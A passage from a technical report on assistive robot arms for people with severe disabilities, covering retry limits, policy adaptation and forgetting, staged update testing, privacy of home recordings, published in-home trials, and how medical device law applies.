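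Recova limits how long the robot keeps trying with a time budget and a rule that a person demonstrates the whole task after two interventions in a row. Such limits can be low because each failed retry is further evidence that something is blocking the grasp. Suppose that after a first missed grasp there is a 75% chance that it was bad luck, in which case each retry works 80% of the time. Otherwise something is blocking the grasp and no retry will work. The first retry then has a 60% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 30% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 9% chance.

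A retry is worth making if

p · B > q · H,

where p is its chance of success, B the benefit of succeeding, q the chance of making things worse and H the harm if that happens. Suppose success saves the user a 30-minute wait, and each attempt has a 2% chance of knocking the mug over. If the mug is empty and knocking it over costs another 30 minutes, any retry with more than a 2% chance of success is worthwhile, so the arm can make all three. If the mug holds hot tea and the user would give up 10 hours to avoid the spill, the chance has to exceed 40%, which allows only one.

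The probabilities would have to come from the arm's own record with similar objects. Near the face, the arm probably shouldn't retry automatically; it should retreat and wait until the user asks again. The software should also count attempts across repeated requests. Otherwise, a user who says "bring the cup" again after each failure would unknowingly reset the limit.

### Recovery in the day of 20 requests

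In the example of 20 daily requests, the detector catches 3.4 of the four failures. If recovery resolves 60% of those, about 1.4 remain. With the 0.6 that the detector misses, about two failures a day, or 14 a week, still need a person. At Recova's 44% recovery rate, it would be about 2.5 a day.

The remaining failures would also be worse on average. Suppose three quarters of detected failures are missed grasps and the rest are drops and spills, and recovery resolves 80% of the missed grasps but none of the drops and spills. Recovery then resolves the same 60% of detected failures overall, but drops and spills make up more than 60% of the unresolved ones.

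If the final check misses 24% of failures, as Guardian did, it would wrongly approve about one failed recovery every three days, given 1.4 unresolved failures a day. The user might then wait for a drink that the software had recorded as delivered.

### Errors that users can fix

A user can sometimes correct an error through the interface, without any learned recovery. *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes a PR2 feeding robot with corrective actions that either the robot or the user could trigger. Five able-bodied people ate yogurt with it, and Henry Evans operated it remotely to feed an able-bodied person. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* reports a later evaluation with nine able-bodied people, in which 16 of 444 runs failed. The causes included false alarms from the monitor,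 which a user could dismiss, and a system freeze, which might need somebody at the machine.

*Towards In-Home Deployments of Physically Assistive Robots*, a 2025 University of Washington thesis based on work with two community researchers who have motor impairments, concludes that users can overcome unexpected events if they can vary how much the robot does by itself. Doing so takes effort with a slow input device. Caregivers may judge errors differently from users, since a spilled bowl can leave the user without lunch and the caregiver with clothes and bedding to change.

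In these feeding studies, only Evans and the participants in the thesis's trials had disabilities, and feeding is just one kind of task. RaC, Recova and FARL report results from laboratories and simulations, with no disabled participants. A first study in a home could use empty plastic cups and record how many failures the arm and the user resolve without anyone else's help, how long each recovery takes, and how often the user would rather have called for help immediately.

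## Adapting a policy to one person's home

If the arm misses the same mug every morning, the user will want the mistake fixed permanently. After installation, engineers can change anything from one setting to every weight in the policy. The table lists the options from the smallest change to the largest.

| Change | Data it needs | Who can supply the data | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored setting or prompt | One choice or sentence | The user | Tasks the setting wasn't meant for |
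| Examples added at run time | A few saved attempts or corrections | The user or a caregiver, during ordinary use | Attempts where the example doesn't fit |
| Low-rank adaptation | Demonstrations, often dozens per task | A caregiver, installer or remote operator | Other tasks, until someone removes the addition |
| Full fine-tuning | Demonstrations, ideally mixed with old ones | The same people | Any task |
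| Reinforcement learning | Hundreds of attempts with known outcomes | The arm, with people who label, reset and often correct | Any task, and objects or people during learning |

### Settings, prompts and saved examples

The smallest change is to store a preference outside the policy, as FEAST does with its speed settings. A prompt can also change the policy's behaviour without changing its weights. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on recordings labelled with their length, quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. The operator then includes the labels for the desired behaviour in the prompt. A speed label of 8,000 means a run of about 8,000 time steps, or 160 seconds at 50 steps per second.

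For a user who prefers slower movement, the speed label in the prompt could be set to a larger number, which indicates a slower run. However, Physical Intelligence's tests used labels typical of fast runs. The label also influences the arm's speed without enforcing a maximum, so it cannot replace the speed limit near the face.

Software can also save corrections and add them to a model's input later. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a language model writes the code that controls the robot. After a detected failure or at the end of an attempt, the robot asks the person for a correction, which the software turns into a short rule or piece of code. The language model receives the saved rules whenever it writes a new program, so the person shouldn't have to repeat a correction.

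Saved recordings are harder to use, because most VLAs have no input for them. π0.7 accepts up to six past images per camera, one second apart, which covers the last few seconds but not a recording from the day before. *VLRLA* (2026) proposes adapting VLAs during use through in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts to earlier attempts in its input while its weights stay the same.

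### Low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W₀. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes that matrix and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A.

For a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, A is an r × d_in matrix and B is a d_out × r matrix. The rank r is usually small, and α scales the addition. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A and B together have 2 · 16 · 4,096 = 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

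Engineers can save A and B as a separate file, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original policy exactly. An arm could have one adapter for the user's mugs and another for their wardrobe, although software would have to choose the right one for each request.

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, which takes more computing power. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service for this. Customers upload demonstrations, run the training on the company's computers, test the result and use its failures to decide what to record next. One customer, the robot maker Almond, spent four days repeating this process to get its robot to smooth the edges of machine parts.

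Few caregivers could run that process, but *RoboPocket* (2026) describes a simpler way to supply the data. A person previews the policy's behaviour in augmented reality on a phone, spots a mistake and records a correction without moving the robot. A server trains on the correction along with the original demonstrations, and the person can preview the new version within minutes. A caregiver could do this between other jobs, but many users cannot hold and move a phone.

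### Reinforcement learning with π*0.6

In *π*0.6*, a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The software uses the label to assign a reward of −1 for every time step before the task succeeds and a large penalty for failing. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the total reward still to come. For an attempt that will succeed, that total is minus the number of steps left.

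The software then calculates how much better or worse a stretch of movement went than expected:

advantage = rewards during the stretch + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the value function predicts that delivering a cup will take another 200 steps. Fifty steps later, it predicts 120 more. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, so the arm is 30 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the cup had slipped and the prediction had risen to 260, the advantage would have been −110.

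Movements above a threshold get the written label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both kinds with their labels but always receives the positive label in use, so failed attempts can stay in the training data without the policy imitating them.

An expert also watches some attempts and takes over when the robot goes wrong. The software labels every corrective movement positive, on the assumption that experts correct well. If the user made the corrections with a single switch, this rule would also label the pauses and one-direction-at-a-time movements positive. Letting the value function score these corrections like any other movement would probably be better.

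After this training, success rates exceeded 90% on every task except folding varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. But each round of training for box assembly used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. The rate of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting rate after the second.

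Even getting a robot to stop making one mistake, folding a shirt with its collar face down, took two rounds of 600 attempts. The robot then succeeded 97% of the time, with no corrections from an expert. At home, a user who asks for a cup five times a day would need 120 days to supply 600 attempts. They could label each one with a yes or no, but somebody else would often have to put the cup back.

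### Learning from many robots

Pooling attempts from many robots makes this faster. In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on the attempts of 16 two-armed robots, and on human interventions where available. The policy averaged 95% success on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, and training typically took a few hours of real-world operation.

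*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) goes further and uses no expert corrections after the initial training. When one of up to 96 robots fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the attempt ended. It searches all the robots' successful attempts for the stretches, typically ten, with the most similar images and joint positions, and trains the policy on these more often. Success on packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. People still had to label outcomes and reset the scenes.

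For users who cannot intervene, recordings of successes in other homes could replace corrections, but the method needs ones from similar situations. If an arm fails beside one user's ventilator tube, there may be no successful recording with a tube in the same place.

Users could also benefit without training a policy at home. π0.7 was trained on data that included runs of several specialised π*0.6 models, and it matched their performance on laundry, espresso and box tasks. Physical Intelligence reports success rates often above 90% on tasks in π0.7's training data, and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot.

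### Learning from spoken corrections

Speech is an attractive way to teach a robot when the user cannot steer it. A person can coach a robot running π0.7 through an unfamiliar task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". Physical Intelligence then trained a second model on the instructions from coached runs so that it could give instructions by itself. On five tasks, the robot did about as well with the second model's instructions as with live coaching, without anyone having to steer it.

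The air-fryer task succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% with it, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). The task may not have been entirely new to the model. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data included another robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside.

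Coaching could work for slow communicators if the arm holds still between instructions. Ten instructions of 25 characters take just over four minutes to type by gaze at one second per character, or about 27 minutes with the single-switch scanning described earlier. Many people would accept that wait once for a task they want every day, but training may need several coached runs. Stored phrases such as "open it" and "a bit higher" would reduce the typing considerably.

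A moving arm is much harder to correct when the user communicates slowly. In *RoboThink* (2026), one policy completed the corrected task in only 7% of runs when the correction came after three action chunks. When the robot first retraced its movements, that policy succeeded in 91% of runs and a second policy in 100%. Three chunks usually last a few seconds at most, so a correction that takes 25 seconds to type will arrive even later. The arm should stop as soon as the user begins to speak or type, and retrace its path only if the path is still clear, though retracing can't undo effects such as a spill.

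A correction may also fix less than the user expects. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections that updated the robot's estimate of what they wanted, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A correction could fix the robot's behaviour immediately, but a change of scene could then expose another error. The robot had learned the preference by the end of a five-stage sequence. Each extra correction takes far more effort for someone who types by gaze than for a fast typist.

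When a user's speech is impaired, the main danger is that the software will save a misheard correction, which can spoil every later attempt, whereas a misheard command spoils only one. If the recogniser gets one correction in ten wrong, 20 saved corrections have an 88% chance of including at least one error. Reading each correction back and saving it only after the user says "yes" would reduce this to 18% if users caught nine errors in ten.

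The software can check some corrections itself. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), which deals with text-based agents, treats a person's factual correction as a hypothesis until observations support or contradict it. If the recogniser turns "the mug is behind the box" into "the mug is in the box", the robot can discover the mistake by looking inside the box. "Stay further from my face" is a preference that a camera can't refute, so the software should accept it once the user confirms it. There seem to be no published tests of these teaching methods with people who have dysarthria.

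### Forgetting

Training a policy on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, an arm trained to handle a new mug may start dropping spoons. This happens because the training changes weights that other tasks also use, and the new data contain no examples of those tasks to correct the changes.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) studies VLAs that learn one task after another through reinforcement learning. Its measure of performance decline on earlier tasks was 40.9% for full fine-tuning and 0.6% for low-rank adaptation. The adapter had a rank of 512, which would give it a quarter as many weights as the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in the example above, so small size alone doesn't explain the difference. The paper's analysis suggests full fine-tuning changed a few layers far more than the rest, while low-rank adaptation spread the changes more evenly.

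Adapters don't always prevent forgetting. In *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026), which studies models of human movement, a single adapter trained on successive tasks typically forgets a great deal. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that raising the rank increases forgetting and, beyond a certain point, no longer helps with the new task. Its experiments used small image classifiers, but these results are a reason to start with a low rank and a separate adapter for each task.

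Engineers can also mix old demonstrations into the new training data, as RoboPocket does. For π*0.6, Physical Intelligence started every round from the original pretrained model because this helped avoid drift. Song and colleagues left π0.5 frozen in Assistron partly to prevent forgetting, but a frozen policy also keeps its existing faults.

An update can raise a policy's average success rate while making it worse at tasks near the user's body. Suppose a user makes 15 requests a day for objects and five for food. An update raises the success rate for objects from 80% to 90% but lowers it for food from 95% to 80%. Total failures drop from 3.25 a day to 2.5, but failures with a fork near the face rise from one every four days to one a day. Engineers should therefore compare versions task by task and reject any update that lowers the success rate of a task near the body.

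### Testing a new version without testing it on the user

Every change to the weights creates a policy that nobody has tested in that home. Testing it on a real task, such as serving breakfast, would expose the user to any mistakes it makes.

Engineers can first run the old and new policies on saved pictures from the home and compare the planned movements. With a flow-matching policy, both versions need the same starting noise, or random variation will look like a difference between the policies. The engineers can then flag any path that enters the protected zone around the face, and any large difference on a task that already worked. Replay endangers nobody, but the pictures don't change in response to the new movements, so it cannot show whether the gripper would hold a mug.

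A simulation responds to the robot's actions, and engineers can use it to repeat a delivery thousands of times in a rough copy of the room. It is good for finding collisions and cases where the arm freezes, but much less convincing at reproducing tea, clothing or a person who coughs.

After that, a staged release limits the harm that remaining faults can do. The new version first runs in the background while the old one moves the arm. Next, it moves an empty plastic cup while the user is out of the arm's reach, then fetches ordinary objects. It approaches the user's face only after these stages, slowly and with a caregiver present. A company with many users could start in its own test rooms, then move to a few volunteers who know they are trying a new version.

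These stages can find common faults, but they are too short to rule out rare ones. To be 95% confident that an arm fails less than 1% of the time, engineers need 299 successes in a row, which takes 15 days at 20 requests a day. The phone-packaging policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* failed twice in 120 tests, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.2% to 6%. The limits on speed and force should therefore stay in place through every update.

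If the new version does badly, the user should be able to restore the old one with a single stored command. The rollback has to include the failure detector that engineers trained for the old version.

Hosted models complicate adapting a policy to one person's home because the provider can change them. Physical Intelligence writes that it can rapidly update the models behind its service. A factory may welcome these updates, but someone who relies on the arm to eat needs a guarantee that the version they know will remain available.

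### When the user changes

Restoring last month's policy can be a mistake if the user's body has changed since then. A person with ALS may lose the strength to hold up their head, so their mouth is several centimetres lower than in every earlier recording. Their reach also shrinks, so the old tray position leaves the cup too far from their hand. Their speech changes too, which affects the speech recogniser and any spoken stop command.

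One remedy is to give old recordings less weight in training:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life).

With a half-life of 30 days, a recording from 90 days ago counts one eighth as much as a new one. The half-life could be much longer for someone with a stable spinal cord injury. But old recordings also help prevent the policy from forgetting what it has learned, so engineers should choose which ones to discount. A recording of the arm lifting a mug from the tray remains useful for years, while one of the cup approaching the user's mouth may be out of date within weeks.

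Saved preferences go out of date. A user who chose fast feeding in spring may have trouble swallowing by autumn. The software could ask about such settings every month and after any hospital stay. It could also regularly measure how long the user takes to give the stop signal, keeping the arm well away from them during the test, and reduce the approach speed if that time has increased.

Progressive illness can make a policy appear to improve. If software counts an attempt as successful whenever the user doesn't intervene, the measured success rate will rise as the user loses the ability to intervene. Training on those labels would reinforce mistakes the user can no longer stop. The software should base labels on an explicit answer from the user or another check, and treat silence as unknown.

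A bad night or an infection may slow the user for only a few days, and a policy retrained on those days would no longer suit the user after recovery. Changing a setting is better because the user can change it back.

### Recordings from the home

All of these methods except adjusting simple settings depend on recordings of a person's home, and often of their body. With a hosted model, images leave the home whenever the arm is working, even when nobody is training the model. Most of the early applications that Physical Intelligence describes used hosted models, and some had trouble with their network connections. Because a connection can fail, the arm's stop and retreat routines have to run locally.

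Running and training the policy at home keeps the recordings there. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, not counting images and intermediate results. That comes to about 7 gigabytes for SmolVLA, which a good home computer can provide, and 80 gigabytes for the five-billion-weight π0.7, which few home computers can. Low-rank adaptation needs much less, because the frozen weights take only two bytes each in a common format. Training could run overnight. But the supplier's engineers would not see the result, so the replay and simulation checks would have to run at home too.

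Reinforcement learning needs each attempt labeled as a success or failure, and if the user doesn't provide the labels, an employee may have to watch a video of the user being washed. The user can make this less common by answering a yes-or-no question after each task, and the software can delete recordings of successful routine tasks after a few days. Bathroom cameras should record nothing for training unless the user has agreed to that specific use.

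Owning the recordings gives a user little protection if the supplier can still view and reuse them. The contract should state who may watch them and for what purpose, and let the user take copies of the recordings and the adapter to another supplier. Users who refuse to share data for product development shouldn't lose the use of the arm, because a person who needs it to drink can't easily refuse under that threat.

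Deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence from a policy already trained on it. If the recording was used to train an adapter used only in one home, engineers can delete the adapter and train another without the recording. If it was used to train a policy shared by thousands of homes, they would have to retrain that policy, and the supplier is unlikely to do so for one person. Users should know which case applies before they agree to be recorded.

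## What in-home deployments have shown

Many people steer a Jaco arm at home every day, but the published home trials of newer assistive robots are short and usually involve one person. The four main trials lasted five to twelve days. In each, the user steered the robot or started scripted motions, and researchers stayed nearby.

### Henry Evans and the PR2

In September 2016, Henry Evans had free use of a PR2 robot in his home for seven days. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (Grice and Kemp, 2018) describes how he steered it through a web page, using a head tracker and a single mouse button. The page showed the view from the robot's head camera with controls drawn on top. Evans clicked on a disc around the gripper to move it one step in the direction of the click, between 1.5 and 25 centimetres depending on the setting. When the cursor hovered over a control, a yellow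 outline showed where a click would send the gripper, so he could notice a mistake before clicking.

The robot did very little by itself beyond computing joint angles and gently closing its fingers around an object. Grice and Kemp argue that such simple functions work consistently in varied situations, which lets the user try new things.

Evans used the robot in 16 sessions totaling 22.5 hours, or about 84 minutes per session. He did household and self-care tasks with it and found some new uses for it. The trial finished without incident, although Grice and Kemp conclude that the robot's speed and error rate need improvement. By itself, 22.5 hours without an incident is compatible with a rate of one incident every 7.5 hours of use.

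Two researchers lived in the house that week. They watched every session, plugged and unplugged the robot, and switched on its safety stop between sessions. After Evans grasped the electric shaver, they connected its power cable. Jane Evans, his wife and main caregiver, learned to start the robot, stop it in an emergency and drive it with a game controller. The researchers did not help Evans steer, so the trial is good evidence that he could operate a PR2, but much weaker evidence that the couple could have kept it running by themselves.

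### Head-worn control of a Stretch

*Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports another seven-day trial with Evans, in August 2023. This time he steered a Stretch robot with a motion sensor on his head. Depending on the mode, tilting his head up or down drove the base forwards and backwards, moved the arm vertically, or worked the gripper. Turning his head rotated the base or the wrist, or extended the arm. He changed modes by clicking a mouse with his left thumb. The robot didn't move until his head was 10 degrees from its starting position, and its speed then rose with the angle up to 35 degrees.

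An earlier version of the interface used sideways head tilts, but Evans can tilt his head only 17 degrees to the side, so the researchers used head turns instead. Evans suggested mounting the sensor on an anti-snoring chin strap because it would stay in place during spasms.

The participant completed all 17 runs of the predefined tasks, 13 of them without a researcher having to reset the robot or the room. Every day he moved a blanket below his knees, wiped his face with a tissue and threw the tissue away. These three tasks together took about 16 and a half minutes on the first day and just under nine on the last, a 47% reduction.

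On the fifth day, the researchers tested Driver Assistance, which helps line up the gripper with an object. The robot receives the command

u = u_h + α · u_a,

where u_h is the user's command, u_a the software's command, and α the software's confidence about which object the user wants. The software scores each object it has detected as 1/(1 + 5d), where d is the distance from the gripper, and sets α to the difference between the two highest scores. If d is in metres, a can 20 centimetres away scores 0.5 and a cup 60 centimetres away scores 0.25, so the assistance works at a quarter of its full strength. If two cups are equally close, it adds nothing. The software never extends the arm, so the user always controls the final reach.

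With this assistance, Evans fetched a can from about three metres away in 70% less time and removed a soiled towel in 46% less. Clearing away two cups took about the same time either way, but without assistance he knocked one over. Each comparison is based on one run per condition.

The robot also moved when Evans did not intend it to. Spasms triggered movement, and so did looking around the room without first switching to idle mode. The sensor's readings sometimes drifted, especially when his legs were shaking in the wheelchair, and he could not notice this until the robot moved. Padmanabha and colleagues suggest that software could detect abrupt head movements and automatically switch the robot to idle.

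### The University of Washington feeding robot

Nanavati and colleagues developed their feeding robot with two men with quadriplegia, both co-authors of the paper. They had planned the first home trial with the man who helped list the possible mishaps, but he died some months before it. His friend Jonathan Ko, who has a C2 injury, continued the work.

The robot is a Jaco arm holding a fork. The user taps a piece of food in the camera image, and software outlines it and picks one of seven skewering motions. The motions are fixed, but the rule for picking one is learned and keeps adjusting to results. The arm then finds the user's face and moves the fork in a straight line to the mouth.

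Ko and five other people first ate a meal with it in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. One researcher ate with them, another took notes, and a third monitored the software.

| User | Bites eaten | Median time per bite | Successful pick-ups | Researcher interventions | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 injury (slower version) | 15 | 2 min 26 s | 79% | 1 | D |
| C5 injury | 24 | 1 min 10 s | 65% | 10 | C |
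| Arthrogryposis (stiff joints from birth) | 31 | 1 min 0 s | 69% | 7 | F |
| C3 injury | 30 | 1 min 10 s | 88% | 3 | A+ |
| C5–6 injury | 23 | 1 min 15 s | 79% | 1 | B+ |
| Ko, C2 injury | 14 | 1 min 41 s | 78% | 2 | A |

The researchers intervened 24 times in 137 bites, about once every six bites, for instance to move the plate, straighten the fork or restart software. People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite. The person who gave the robot an F already had a technique for feeding himself that did much of what the robot did.

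Ko then used the robot at home for five days and fed himself ten meals, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. The robot picked up at least 80% of bites by itself in five meals and delivered at least 80% by itself in six. In the others, Ko combined automatic motions with steering.

The room and the equipment caused several of the problems. Reflections on Ko's forehead made the software detect faces that were not there, so he had a caregiver put a cap on him. Transport had damaged a camera mount, which shifted the fork's aim by a few millimetres and could make food roll away. In some lighting, face detection was so unreliable that Ko did not want the arm to approach on its own. He worked out a waiting position from which the arm could bring the fork straight to his mouth by turning a single joint, and could then feed himself by pressing one button. He disliked the robot approaching at eye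 level, but none of his adjustments changed this.

Ko met three of the five goals he had set: eating while watching television, eating alongside a caregiver, and eating while a caregiver did other work. He could not eat breakfast or a snack while working, because he writes by dictation and could not read his screen while watching the robot.

### Twelve days of muscle-signal control

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* reports on a 39-year-old man who had lived with a C5 spinal cord injury for 19 years and had never used a robot at home. He wore a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm. When he tried to bend or turn his wrists, the electrodes picked up weak muscle signals even if his wrists barely moved. A classifier turned these signals into commands for a Stretch robot.

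He attempted 11 tasks. In the first five days, he practised drinking from a cup, switching off a light, moving a curtain and opening a door, the last of these with a joystick. In the final seven days, he continued the drinking task and added seven others:

- putting a lid on a cup
- scratching his shoulder
- wiping a table
- wiping his face
- fetching an energy drink from the kitchen
- bringing over a large towel
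- holding up a tablet to photograph his aquarium, which he had suggested himself

Completed tasks took between 124 and 754 seconds. The paper does not report success rates. Repeating the drinking task every day shortened it by about 33 seconds a day.

Recording and training took about 30 minutes each day, including rests, although 10 minutes of muscle data could be enough. Skipping this step would have risked lower accuracy. For the right hand, a classifier trained only on recordings from other days averaged 87% accuracy and fell to 56% on one day, while one trained on the same day's recordings averaged 97%. After a night without sleep, the user appeared to miss several cues during recording.

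Three functions shared some of the control:

1. Automatic alignment moved the robot into line with an object that the user named. It became available on the ninth day. Once it mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid, which contributed to a delay of more than a minute. He learned to ask for the "cup with lid" instead of the "cup".
2. Room navigation followed a planned route to another room, but only while he kept giving a command to move. With alignment, it reduced the time for fetching the energy drink from 738 seconds to an average of 517. This compares one run without assistance and two with it.
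3. A laser scanner slowed the base near obstacles.

The third function did not protect the user from the arm, so he had to watch it directly and through the cameras. A steering error made the arm and wrist touch his torso. The contact did not injure him, and the robot's motors are built to stop a joint that meets too much resistance. But his earlier injury had also taken away sensation, so he may not have felt the pressure. A researcher was close enough to stop the robot, but someone using it alone would not have that help.

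### Stretch 4

Hello Robot released Stretch 4 in May 2026 for $29,950. According to the company, its arm, lift and base move twice as fast as those of Stretch 3, and its reach is 10% longer. At full speed, the arm would travel twice as far before a user could give a stop signal. Stretch 4 has more sensors for detecting people, including two laser scanners that cover its surroundings, but having these sensors is not evidence that it will stop in time.

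Hello Robot says that people with severe mobility impairments have used Stretch in pilots to fetch water, close blinds and feed themselves, controlling it with a phone app. Its announcement gives no number of users, success rates or hours of use. It quotes Evans, who has worked with the company for some time, as saying that Stretch 4 is his only means of interacting with his physical surroundings. His view matters because he has used so many assistive robots, but his endorsement in a press release doesn't show how often the robot fails or in what ways.

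Hello Robot's founders are cautious about how ready the Stretch 4 is. In *Hello Robot's latest Stretch 4 is bigger, faster, and stronger* (Wessling, 2026), chief executive Aaron Edsinger says the company is still building the safety layer and would not call the robot safety-certified. Charlie Kemp, the chief technology officer and co-author of the PR2 study, expects to need another version before selling an assistive product. He wants to see people use the robot happily every day over long periods before expanding that use.

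One early user, Georgena, has multiple sclerosis and finds it hard to leave home. Her sisters took a Stretch 4, fitted with a tablet in place of its gripper, to an aquarium, and she drove it around remotely. The founders' account suggests that some people may value the robot for visiting places as well as for handling objects, though the visit is little evidence of how well it would bring her a cup.

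### Learned policies in these homes

No user in the four home studies relied on a learned manipulation policy without a researcher present. Learned software recognised speech, muscle signals, faces and objects, but people or conventional controllers produced the arm's movements. When a learned component misidentified a cup as a lid, the error was harmless because the user controlled what happened next. With a vision-language-action model, the same error could cause a faulty grasp.

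The home tests of π0.5 and FEAST come closer, but neither shows what happens when a policy fails while the person who needs help is home alone. The man who used π0.5 could take over from it, and FEAST ran scripted skills with experimenters on hand.

### Set-up, mounting and caregivers' work

Researchers did most of the preparation in these trials. Before Ko's meals, one researcher set up the robot and tried some test bites while another cut the food. Without researchers, this work would fall to caregivers, and Ko's caregivers were often too rushed in the morning to set up a robot. He thought it reasonable for them to feed him themselves if preparing the robot took too long.

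If a caregiver can feed somebody 24 bites at 25 seconds each, the meal takes ten minutes. If the caregiver needs 15 minutes to mount the robot, position the plate and clean up, they spend five minutes more than if they had fed the user themselves, even if the robot feeds the user perfectly. The robot may still be worth having because the user eats at their own pace and the caregiver can do laundry during the meal, as one of Ko's caregivers did. But a claim that the robot saves care time should include setup and cleanup.

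The arm's position caused problems on both wheelchair-mounted and mobile robots. The laptop, mouth joystick and stop button on Ko's wheelchair left the arm so little room that he compared its movements to threading a needle. In the 12-day study, the mobile robot was lower than the user's face, so it had to tilt its wrist up to bring the straw to his mouth. Kemp gives the height of people in power wheelchairs as a reason for making Stretch 4 taller.

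Before Ko's trial, an occupational therapist worked with him to identify his mealtime routines and goals. The therapist later judged that the robot had raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision" on a scale used by Medicare, the US public health insurer. That is a real improvement, but "supervision" means that a caregiver remains on standby, so the rating does not show that Ko could safely eat alone.

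In the published accounts, it was mostly users, caregivers and researchers who changed the surroundings. Ko had people move his laptop and mouth joystick. In Evans's 2023 trial, the team used a soft spoon with a handle that suited the gripper, and put playing cards in a wheel that the robot could turn. Occupational therapists already do similar work, so a home service would probably need to pay for several of their visits, including some after the user has had time to find problems. Caregivers also learn by trial and error. One of Ko's caregivers found that the robot could pick up her carrots but not her courgettes, and thought that after several more meals she would be able to prepare suitable food.

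### Which parts users wanted to control

Ko valued being able to take over when the robot kept missing food. He called it "weirdly empowering" to decide how he ate, even if it took three times as long. But when the researchers showed him the obstacle map the software used for planning and discussed letting him edit it, he told them to automate it completely.

Evans preferred to steer without a screen for tasks around his face and body, but he said the head-worn system's biggest limitation was its shortage of automatic routines. He suggested programming routines through a web page and starting them with the head sensor or by voice. Both men wanted control over movements near their bodies and were happy for software to handle chores such as planning a route, so a single autonomy setting for the whole robot would suit neither of them well.

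### Evidence from one or two people

A deployment with a single user can show that something is possible and expose problems that a laboratory would miss, such as the shine on Ko's forehead, which nobody had planned for. But one success is almost no evidence of how many other people would succeed. If researchers had chosen users at random, one success out of one would be compatible with any true success rate above 5%, and six out of six with any rate above 61%. Instead, they worked with people who were interested in robots, could spare several days and had room for the equipment.

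The same people also appear repeatedly. Evans tested the PR2 feeding robot, helped design the PR2's web interface, co-wrote the paper on the wince detector and now endorses Stretch 4. He is unusually skilled at steering robots with a thumb click and small head movements, and a new user could need much longer to learn. Ko helped develop the robot he evaluated. Such involvement improves the design and probably makes the criticism more precise, but it also gives the evaluator a stake in the result. Nanavati and colleagues acknowledge that more users are needed to check for this bias. Companies can have a stake too. Hello Robot lent the robot for Evans's 2023 trial, and one of its employees co-wrote both that study and the feeding study.

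The researchers' presence affected Ko's behaviour as well as safety. He said that if they had not been there, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another, without feeling guilty about keeping anyone waiting. One of his two failed goals might therefore have succeeded if he had been alone, but nobody would have been there to straighten the fork.

Larger studies are possible if the robot doesn't have to be installed in each home. In the other half of their work, Grice and Kemp had 15 novices across the United States steer a PR2 in Atlanta over the internet, using whatever they normally used to control a computer, including eye gaze, voice and a stick held in the mouth. On a 57-point test of reaching and grasping, their median score was 3 with their own arms and 17 with the robot. After an average of 72 minutes of training and practice, 12 of the 15 also used the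 robot to bring a bottle's straw to a mannequin's mouth.

The study shows that people other than Evans can steer such a robot, and its participants had conditions ranging from muscular dystrophy to ALS. Of the 37 people who enrolled, 14 did not meet the criteria for impairment, others left because of illness, lack of time or a slow internet connection, and one person with advanced ALS died before finishing. A home trial that lasts months would have to plan for such losses, and for users whose abilities change during the trial.

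## Regulating updates to a learned policy

A company that sells an assistive arm will want to keep improving the arm's learned policy after customers have it at home. Whether anyone outside the company checks those updates depends first on whether the law treats the arm as a medical device.

### Medical device or household robot

In the United States and the European Union, whether an assistive robot arm counts as a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer sells it for, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising. The US definition covers products intended to treat or relieve disease or to affect how the body functions. The definition in the EU's Medical Device Regulation expressly includes products that compensate for an injury or disability.

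The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the example of Lego Mindstorms, a kit for building toy robots. The kit carries little risk as a toy, but if somebody uses the same parts to drive a rehabilitation device, errors can affect the health of vulnerable people.

Kinova advertises Jaco to people with conditions such as ALS, muscular dystrophy and quadriplegia, so Jaco is clearly a medical device. A household robot sold for tidying rooms probably isn't one, even if a buyer with ALS has it bring a cup to their mouth. In the US it would fall under consumer-product law, which generally requires no approval before sale, and in the EU mainly under machinery law. If the supplier advertised it for feeding people with paralysis, medical device law would apply to the same hardware and policy. Suppliers therefore have an incentive to call a robot general-purpose for as long as they can.

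### How FDA classes arms and feeding aids

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices carry the lowest risk and need only general controls, such as registration, labelling and injury reports. Class II adds special controls, such as specific tests, and class III requires approval based on scientific evidence. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead take the De Novo route.

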